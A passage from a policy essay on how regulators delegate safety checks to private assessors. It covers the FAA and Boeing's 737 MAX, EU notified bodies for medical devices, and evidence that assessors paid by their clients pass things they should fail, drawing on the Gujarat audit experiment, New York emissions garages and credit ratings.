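The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. The original version relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered the software repeatedly. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

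The House transportation committee published its report on the crashes in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Several of its findings concern the unit:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Some authorised representatives knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.
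- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to this.
- In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging, in one case over the protection of the MAX's rudder cable from engine debris. This problem is separate from delegation, because it could also occur at an agency that did all of its own checking.

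Defenders of delegation can reasonably argue that the FAA might have missed the danger anyway. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but that key FAA certification engineers didn't. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The FAA had never delegated that decision, so a regulator that decides for itself can still get it wrong if the firm hides what it knows.

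That argument is right, but it doesn't clear the unit. The unit's members were Boeing employees whose job was to act for the FAA, and some of them knew about problems that FAA engineers would have wanted to hear about. But they reported to Boeing managers, who had a schedule to meet. Raising a concern would have been easier under the older system, in which representatives dealt directly with FAA engineers.

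### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks for its unit. Manufacturers can't stop unit members from talking to the FAA, and a supervisor who pressures them can be fined. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that MAX pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds.

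The law also set up an expert panel to review how well these units work. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left managers less room to interfere or retaliate, but that retaliation was still possible. Boeing still employed the unit's members after they were approved.

The case for keeping delegation is largely practical. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, the FAA would have to recruit engineers with current knowledge of aircraft design, most of whom work for manufacturers. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep improving it rather than replace it.

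Elwell's figure is a good argument against ending delegation, but it doesn't justify delegating any particular task. Most of the work of certifying an airliner is routine, such as checking that seats and wiring meet established standards, and the FAA would gain little by doing that itself. Reviewing MCAS was a small part of the work, and keeping it in-house would have taken a few FAA engineers' time.

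The FDA's eligibility rules are a reasonable model. The agency delegates the review of devices it already understands and reviews novel ones itself. If a proposed change to a familiar device raises new concerns, the FDA can take over the review. The FAA had a similar power over the 737 MAX, but to use it well the agency had to know that something was new, and Boeing had reasons to play that down. So a regulator that delegates based on novelty shouldn't rely on the firm, or on assessors who answer to the firm, to say what is novel.

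How much work an agency takes on by keeping the final decision also depends on how much its officials have to read. With a well-written memo, an official might make a sound decision on a 510(k) in a few hours. No memo of that length could cover an airliner, so the FAA has to choose which parts to examine closely. It has also taken back some tasks and later returned them in part. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and had its own inspectors do it instead. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

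## Approving enough competent assessors

Officials rely completely on private assessors when they delegate the final decision, and even when they keep it, they work from a file that an assessor has prepared. The government therefore has to choose which private bodies can do the work. If it approves almost anyone who applies, firms can look for a careless assessor. If it approves only a few, firms have to wait for an assessment, and some may have to stop selling safe products in the meantime. The EU has had both problems with medical devices since 2012.

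### What an applicant has to show

A testing company that wants to certify hip implants in the EU applies to its country's authority for notified bodies and lists the types of device it wants to assess. If the authority approves the application, that list becomes the company's scope. A company approved only for hip implants can't certify pacemakers until it has shown that it employs people who understand them.

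Under the *Requirements to be met by notified bodies* (2017), an annex to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the company must also document who owns and controls it. It can't make or sell the devices it assesses or consult for their makers, and its reviewers' pay can't depend on the results they reach. Someone who reviews the hip's design needs a relevant degree and four years' experience in healthcare products or related work, including two with the technology in question. The company must carry liability insurance that matches the risk of the devices. In theory this adds a little to the overseer's supervision, because an insurer that expects to pay for bad certificates will charge a careless assessor more.

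Reviewers leave and devices change, so approvals have to be rechecked. In the EU, the national authority checks each notified body every year, and a European team currently reassesses it fully every five years. CMS, the Medicare agency, approves a hospital accreditor for at most six years at a time.

### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

Overseers rarely write all of these criteria themselves. Many rely on a family of standards from ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, and let an accreditation body check whether an assessor meets them.

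| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Competent staff, impartiality, a decision by someone who didn't do the evaluation | Whether the product standard is any good, and how often certificates turn out to be wrong |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Auditors' competence, a two-stage first audit, yearly follow-up, renewal every three years | Whether the firm's products are safe |
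| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories | Valid methods, calibrated equipment, known measurement error | Whether the test is the right one, and whether the sample resembles what the firm sells |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Independence from the assessors they accredit, regular visits, reassessment at least every five years | Whether the accredited assessors reach correct verdicts |

The laboratory standard comes closest to testing whether an assessor gets the right answer. Several laboratories can measure the same sample, and one whose result is far from the others has to find out why. The two certification standards have no real equivalent. An accreditor reads some of the certifier's files, interviews its staff and watches a few of them at work, but doesn't have to submit a faulty product to see whether the certifier passes it. A certifier with qualified staff and tidy files can therefore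 meet the standard and still certify a dangerous hip implant.

The standards are also general. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products as different as fire doors and organic food, so overseers usually add requirements for their own field. A newer standard adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. The standards allow the client to pay the certifier, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this as a threat to impartiality that the certifier is expected to manage. None of the standards covers how many assessors a country needs.

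### Shopping for a lenient notified body

Before 2017, each member state designated the notified bodies on its own territory, using a short list of criteria in EU directives. A certificate from any of them let the maker sell its device throughout the EU, so a maker that expected trouble in one country could go to another. Patients everywhere in the EU depended on the weakest authority. If each of 27 authorities had a 95% chance of doing its job properly, and their failures were independent, the chance that all 27 did so would be about 25%.

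Opinions differed on how well this worked. In *Notified bodies*, Cohen (2012) recalls a debate in the US Congress the year before, in which one view held that the European system was "slick and efficient" and another that it was "opaque and patchy". Both could have been true, depending on which notified body a manufacturer chose.

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tested how easy it was to shop around for a notified body. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), undercover reporters invented an all-metal hip implant, the Changi TMH, based on a device recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They took it to 14 of the system's 78 notified bodies, in five countries. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes the reporters posing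 as a Chinese device company and discussing a European licence in a Seoul office block, which suggests that a notified body's sales staff could be a long way from the authority that supervised it.

Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that the hip got provisional approval in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side rather than the patients', and its fee depended on whether the device passed. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two notified bodies in Turkey, which isn't an EU member but can approve devices under the same scheme, offered to loosen their requirements to speed up approval.

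A spokesman for SGS, one of the notified bodies, told the *Telegraph* that its technical review would have found the problem with an all-metal hip and refused it. That may well be true, since sales representatives don't carry out the review and a provisional approval isn't a certificate. The 14 bodies in the reporters' test also weren't a random sample, so the test is weak evidence of how many of the 78 were lax. But a maker with a bad design needs only one body willing to approve it, and the reporters seem to have found more than one.

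The EU was already under pressure from the scandal over PIP, a French firm that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a European certificate. In 2013 the Commission tightened the rules on designation. It acknowledged in the recitals (available on EUR-Lex) that designating authorities "do not necessarily have all the product related knowledge" they sometimes needed to judge a notified body's work. It told them to consult the authorities that police devices on the market, and it brought in experts from other countries to help assess applicants. Some notified bodies then withdrew or lost their designation, and fewer than 60 remained by 2019.

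### Making every body apply again

In April 2017 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It gave existing notified bodies no automatic place in the new system. Each one had to apply again, and the national authority could no longer handle the application by itself:

- The national authority checks the application and writes a preliminary report.
- The Commission appoints a joint assessment team, normally of three experts. One comes from the Commission and the other two from member states other than the applicant's own.
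- The team and the national authority read the file, visit the applicant and list its faults.
- The applicant proposes corrections, and the authority and the team check them.
- A group of national regulators from across the EU makes a recommendation, and the national authority decides. Other member states then have 28 days to object.

The national authority still decides, but it can't quietly approve a weak applicant, because experts from two other countries have visited the applicant's offices and read its files. That addresses the problem the fake hip exposed, since a body in one country can certify devices for patients in all the others.

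Approval is slow because most of these steps have to wait for the one before. The British company BSI received the first designation in January 2019, 14 months after applications opened. When the MDR took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 bodies could certify devices under it.

### What followed

The new rules also applied to devices that were already on sale, so makers of existing products needed new certificates too. Their old ones were due to run out by May 2024. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the Commission, gives running totals under the MDR:

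| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 12 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

(The number of applications fell slightly at the end because a few notified bodies changed how they count them.)

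In late 2022, the Commission counted about 22,800 certificates issued under the old rules, of which about 17,000 would expire in the first five months of 2024. Notified bodies had issued roughly 1,500 new certificates in the previous 13 months. At that rate, replacing the old ones would have taken more than 16 years.

In March 2023 the EU extended the validity of old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device, as long as the maker met certain conditions. One was to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, which probably explains why notified bodies received more than 5,500 applications between February and June of that year.

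The extension kept devices available, but it also means that a device certified by an undemanding notified body under the old directives can stay on sale for more than four years past the original deadline. A body approved under the new rules has to supervise the device in the meantime, which helps, but that body may not have reviewed the design yet.

Notified bodies have since sped up. They issued about 7,000 certificates in the year to October 2025, up 43% from about 4,900 the year before. The average number of bodies in the survey rose by only about 12%, so most of the increase came from each body doing more. Some had only recently been approved and were still getting started. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR had yet to issue a certificate covering both a firm's quality system and a product. Counting approved assessors therefore overestimates how much work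 they can do.

The queue for certification is probably a good deal shorter than the gap of about 15,000 between applications and certificates. The gap includes applications that firms withdrew or that notified bodies refused. Also, 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, and one application can produce more than one certificate.

Waiting times are a better guide to whether there are enough assessors. In February 2026, among notified bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a quality system and a product, 51% reported that issuing one takes 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and 41% reported that it takes longer. Reaching a signed contract took less than two months in 65% of cases. Most of the delay therefore comes during the assessment, after a maker has found a notified body.

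### Who is to blame for the delays

Manufacturers mostly blame the rules. In autumn 2025 the Commission asked for views on revising the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests, and respondents complained of disproportionate costs and complexity, especially for small firms. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the complexity. The finding doesn't show how many of the dropped products mattered to patients. A firm facing a new fee for each product will drop the ones that hardly sell, and these can include devices for rare diseases as well as products few patients would miss. The European Parliament (2024) called for a revision partly because of continuing problems with devices for children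 and for small groups of patients.

Notified bodies put more of the blame on makers. In the Austrian institute's survey, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete, and 15 said that fewer than a quarter were. The reasons they gave for refusing applications point the same way:

| Reason for refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| Device outside the notified body's scope | 156 |
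| Incomplete application | 131 |
| Wrong classification of the product or device | 85 |
| Notified body short of resources | 30 |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 |
| Other | 109 |

A shortage of resources accounts for only about 6% of refused applications. This figure probably understates the problem, because an overloaded notified body can accept a new client and make it wait. The most common reason for refusal, that the device is outside the body's scope, is also partly a capacity problem, because a maker may find that only a few of the 52 notified bodies can assess its device.

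Team-NB (2025), the notified bodies' association, wanted the law to accept a wider range of data as clinical evidence, which it said would help devices that had trouble getting a certificate. It also proposed remote audits and machine-readable files. Both would save its members time, so an official should ask what a reviewer would miss by not visiting the factory.

Patients may get a faulty hip implant if the government approves a lax assessor, and a catheter that a child needs may disappear from the market if it approves too few assessors. Few of the submissions to the Commission's consultation came from groups that speak for patients. Of the 427 submissions, 260 came from companies and business associations, 36 from non-governmental organisations and one from a consumer organisation, so the Commission heard much more about the cost of the rules than about the harm they prevent.

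The European Commission's evaluation, summarised in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), concluded that the regulations were making devices safer and the system more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from stricter approval of notified bodies, because the EU tightened the rules on clinical evidence at the same time. Submitting another fake hip for certification to a sample of notified bodies would be a cheap way to find out.

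### Strictness and capacity

To some extent, the EU had to choose between good assessors and enough of them, since qualified reviewers are scarce and a higher bar excludes some applicants. But much of the trouble arose because the EU fixed the date on which firms would need new certificates before it knew how many notified bodies would be able to issue them. When the bodies were slow to arrive, it had to move the date.

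An overseer could instead tie the firms' deadline to the number of approved assessors. For example, the duty to hold a certificate might begin 18 months after the overseer has approved at least five assessors for that type of product. But this would give nobody much reason to hurry. Firms that dislike the rule would be happy to see few assessors approved, and a company considering becoming an assessor would have to hire reviewers without knowing when their work would start. A fixed date with a published fallback might work better. The overseer could announce in advance that if there are too few assessors by then, its own staff will review the riskiest products and the rest will get more time.

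Another option is to start with the riskiest products and bring in the others later, so that the few assessors aren't overloaded. The 2023 extension did this belatedly by giving lower-risk devices an extra year. Lowering the standard for all assessors has the worst record. It relieves the shortage quickly, but it's how the EU came to have 78 notified bodies of uneven quality.

### The revision the Commission has proposed

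In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR and the regulation on diagnostic tests, and estimated that this would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not publish a full impact assessment, saying that there were no viable alternatives to the measures and that time was short.

Joint assessment teams would stay, and the Commission would streamline how they handle applications. The teams would also help monitor notified bodies at least every two years after approval, and the full reassessment every five years would end. This is a good exchange in principle, because teams that visit more often can catch a decline sooner, provided they read some recent files and don't just check that the paperwork is in order.

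Makers would get several changes they had asked for. The Commission could set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees, and small firms would pay less. Notified bodies would examine fewer technical files for lower- and medium-risk devices. This would increase capacity by reducing the work, but it relies on the Commission being right about which devices are low-risk.

RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, has broadly welcomed the changes for diagnostic tests. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, also supports simplification, but wants predictable timetables and no new differences between notified bodies in different countries.

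The proposal isn't law yet. The parliamentary rapporteur's draft report, published in July 2026, contained more than 130 amendments (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica reported that the Parliament would vote in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states' governments also have to agree.

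A narrower change is already in force. Under rules the Commission adopted in spring 2026, notified bodies will have to follow common requirements on quotations and timelines from February 2027, and on monitoring the length and cost of assessments from May 2027, according to BSI's *Annex VII* (2026). Makers could then compare notified bodies on speed and price, which is useful as long as the bodies don't compete by doing less careful assessments.

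### Who should approve the assessors

The European Commission's proposal keeps member states in charge of notified bodies, although stakeholders in its evaluation had called for more central control. National authorities have the advantage of being close to the bodies they supervise, and they can handle applications in parallel, so one slow authority doesn't hold up the rest. But the necessary expertise is spread thinly across 27 countries. A national authority may also hesitate to close a local employer when most of the patients who would be harmed live elsewhere. And authorities can read the same rules differently, especially since the guidance they agree on is, in the Commission's words, "by definition not compulsory".

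A central authority would apply one reading of the rules and have no local employer to protect. When the Parliament was working on the MDR in 2013, its rapporteur, Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, went further and wanted a central procedure for approving the riskiest devices themselves, but member states kept the notified bodies. More recently, in Medtech Insight's *Why Notified Bodies Are Now The Focus Of Centralized Oversight Efforts*, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt said that notified bodies exercise delegated state authority and that the market for their services needs more regulation. The main risk of a central authority is that if it is understaffed or too cautious, no new assessor gets approved anywhere, and there is no other authority to show that the work could be done faster.

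The third possibility is to let approving bodies compete. In the United States, laboratories can choose among private accreditors such as ANAB and A2LA. This should make approval faster and cheaper. It also recreates the problem of the fake hip among accreditors, because an assessor that fears a strict accreditor can pay a different one. For this reason, the EU's 2008 regulation on accreditation prohibits national accreditation bodies from competing with each other.

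For medical devices, the best of these is probably the EU's current system, in which national authorities decide and outsiders take part in the assessment. Its main fault is that it is slow, though hiring more experts for the joint teams could shorten the wait for applicants. Central approval is worth the delay mainly when a mistake would be both serious and hard to reverse, as with an implant that surgeons would have to remove. For most other products, mistakenly approving an assessor matters less if somebody checks the assessor's work afterwards.

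## Deciding who chooses and pays the assessor

Even an assessor with qualified staff and a spotless application can have a reason to approve a weak product if the firm being assessed chooses the assessor, pays its fee and can choose another next time. This arrangement is called client-pays, and Medicare's hospital accreditors, Europe's notified bodies and the FDA's outside reviewers all use it.

The client-pays model costs taxpayers little, puts the expense on the firms that profit from the product, and lets a firm find an assessor that knows its technology. Assessors also have reputations to protect, since a certificate from one that passes everybody should lose its value. It is unclear how often this is enough to prevent lenient assessments.

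### How client-pays produces false passes

The most obvious pressure on assessors to pass clients is repeat business. Suppose a client would bring an assessor $10,000 a year in profit for five years, but has an even chance of leaving if it fails. An honest fail then costs the assessor $25,000 on average. If losing its approval would cost the assessor $1 million, a false pass is more profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 2.5%.

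Consulting fees make this much worse. If advising the same client brings in another $190,000 a year, an honest fail costs the assessor $500,000 on average, and a false pass is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. The assessor may also end up checking its own advice. In 2000, Enron, the American energy company that collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services.

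Staff also move between assessors and clients. An examiner who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to be lenient, and it is harder to doubt the client's figures when a former colleague prepared them. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if a member of an audit team leaves to become a senior finance officer at the client, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing that company again. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

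Shopping for leniency can produce false passes even if no assessor changes its behaviour. Firms that fail go elsewhere until somebody passes them, as the reporters with the fake hip did, so clients move from strict assessors to lenient ones. Bond ratings give some idea of how leniency is rewarded. In 2010 the credit rating agencies Moody's and Fitch moved their ratings of American municipal bonds onto a different scale, which raised many of them. The study *Do rating agencies benefit* reports that both agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share. The agencies weren't cheating, but they gained from giving higher ratings.

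*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds.

These pressures don't prove that any particular assessor is lenient. The unbroken run of favourable recommendations from the FDA's outside reviewers, for example, could have an innocent explanation. To measure false passes, somebody has to re-examine what the assessors passed.

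### The Gujarat experiment

Four economists did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to send the Gujarat Pollution Control Board a yearly report from a private assessor, known locally as an environmental auditor. The plant chose and paid the assessor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of its chimneys and drains.

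The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. Assessors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the overseer, the plants and the assessors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking the readings properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many assessors can't have taken all the readings.

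The economists worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that the scheme covered around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and divided them at random. The 240 control plants carried on as before. For the other 233, four things changed over two years, 2009 and 2010:

- A random draw decided which assessor each plant had to use.
- The assessor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised, instead of a fee from the plant.
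- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-test a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an assessor's readings matched the re-tests. The least accurate quarter of assessors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-tested a sample of control plants without warning the assessors, so the economists could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table shows false passes for all pollutants, and how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

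| | Control plants | Plants in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to assessors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-tests | 19% | 14% |

Assessors reported that 7% of the control plants broke the limit for particles, but the re-tests found that 59% did. The assessors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new scheme cut false passes by about 80%, although too many readings still fell just under the limit.

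Some assessors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be explained only by better assessors joining.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the 0.21 estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the economists capped the highest 1% of readings.

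Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Plants probably responded to honest reports only where the board was likely to act on them. When the board's own inspectors found a reading above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit.

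Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They call these figures far from definitive because the estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

#### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new scheme got all four changes, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool, the re-tests or the accuracy bonus. The bonus may have contributed, because reported pollution at these plants jumped when it began, at the start of the second year, while reports from the control plants didn't. But no group of plants had the other three changes without the bonus that year, so something else that changed then could be responsible.

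Each part also seems to depend on the others. If nobody re-tests the readings, a randomly assigned assessor can take a bribe or skip the work and keep the fee. If the plant still chooses the assessor, a reputation for leniency brings in business, which makes re-tests less of a deterrent. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the readings, even an assessor with no wish to please the plant may make them up.

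The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether it took a long and expensive experiment to show that independent assessors do better than ones the plant picks and pays, and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned assessors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The existing scheme was easy to improve on, and an official might learn more from a comparison with government inspectors. But it wasn't obvious in advance that false passes would fall by four-fifths, or that plants would pollute less in response. The blogger also thought the study gave the board the momentum to overcome resistance to reform.

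### Garages in New York

Gujarat's plants both chose their auditors and bargained over the fee, so either the choice or the low fees could have weakened the audits. New York State's vehicle emissions tests help separate the two because the state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The private garages that run the tests can't compete by charging less, and customers mostly want a pass.

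*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

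Higher pass rates near rivals don't prove that garages cheat. Garages in busy areas might be better at repairs, or see better-kept cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where cheating would leave a different pattern:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby.
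- The test reads the car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by wiping its memory. The rules made this easier to get away with for cars built before the 2001 model year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and rivals made no clear difference to their pass rates.

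New garages, which have few regular customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did.

Garages make most of their money from repairs. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to come back to the same garage the next year. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs about $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep half of that after direct costs. Even a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of keeping the owner's business therefore costs the garage $55 a year, twice the price of the more expensive test.

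The evidence is observational, and it covers pass rates rather than actual emissions. But the three checks give consistent results, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of them. Fixing the fee doesn't stop leniency as long as customers can choose another garage. New York's inspectors also audited every garage at least once in 2010, and the state suspended or revoked 175 licences that year.

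### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

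While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. General changes in the economy or the bond market can't explain the rise, because they would have moved Moody's ratings too. According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year, which implies a typical bond issue of about $50 million.

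The pattern of the rating increases makes it less likely that S&P had been too strict before 1974 and that Moody's had been right. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would probably bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. An agency that was just correcting its standards would have had no reason to single out those bonds.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It argues that the arrangement still gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that lower-rated bonds defaulted more often than higher-rated ones over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be too generous. If one in 50 bonds in the top grade defaults and one in ten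 in the next grade, an investor who thought the top grade meant one default in 1,000 has been badly misled.

### Ratings with the force of law

American regulators gave these ratings legal force. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds that had good ratings from agencies it recognised. Regulators later wrote similar rules for money-market funds and insurers. A good rating therefore worked much like a certificate, because it let a bank or fund hold a bond without an official having to examine it.

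Rules that relied on ratings weakened the main restraint on agencies paid by the clients they rate. Investors who use a rating to avoid losses will stop trusting a lenient agency, but those who need it to satisfy a regulator may not mind leniency. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) points out that under such rules a rating could change the demand for a bond even if it contained no information about risk.

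For the same reason, making investors pay isn't enough. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who wanted those yields could then hold the bonds without the extra capital that a lower rating would have required. Both issuers and investors can gain from a generous rating, so officials should ask who benefits from a false pass before they change who pays.

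After the financial crisis, Congress tried to remove the legal force of credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave federal agencies a year to review their rules and ordered them to replace references to ratings with their own standards of creditworthiness. In 2012 bank regulators told banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower could repay. The SEC took longer, removing ratings from its main rule for money-market funds in 2015 and from a rule on trading during new bond issues in 2023.

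Congress let issuers keep paying the agencies that rate their securities. The Senate had voted 64 to 35 for a stronger measure, under which a board would have chosen which agency gave each new mortgage-backed or similar security its first rating. The final act replaced this measure with a study by the SEC, which published its findings in 2012 without adopting the plan.

The removal also has drawbacks. A large bank can analyse its own bonds, but a small one may pay somebody else to do it, or quietly go on using ratings. Regulators also took years to find replacements, probably in part because they had relied on the agencies for so long.

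### When assessors capture the overseer

Capture usually means that a client biases an assessor's judgement. Assessors can also bias the overseer's, for instance by shaping the standards they apply. In the American children's privacy scheme, assessors write the guidelines, and some opposed the FTC's plan to add data security to their reviews. Their advice may well be good, since they know which tests work in practice. But an overseer that hears only from assessors can't easily tell whether they object to a rule because it is bad or because it is inconvenient for them.

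Assessors also gain from rules that require firms to use them. South Korea changed its rules after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. Since 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years has had to use one chosen by the financial authorities for the next three. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, listed companies' average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021.

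Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that a study commissioned by the regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality from the reforms. Companies wanted to abolish the scheme, while the accounting industry proposed only to adjust the periods (Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*). The attempt to revise it stalled in 2023. Accountants had a financial interest in the scheme, since their fees had more than doubled. They may also sincerely think that it prevents fraud, and prevented fraud is hard to count.

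An assessor has the most influence when the overseer can't do the work without it, as the FAA couldn't without Boeing's unit. India's pollution regulators may become similarly dependent. In 2025 the environment ministry introduced private environmental assessors nationally to make up for staff shortages at the state pollution boards, where 5,671 of 11,562 posts were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If the boards stop trying to fill those posts, they will have fewer and fewer people who can tell a good report from a bad one.

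The FDA is in a better position, because it still reviews nearly all applications itself. An overseer doesn't need to do that much of the work. If its own staff assess even one product in ten from start to finish, it will have people who can question an assessor's file, argue with assessors about a draft standard and step in when an assessor closes.

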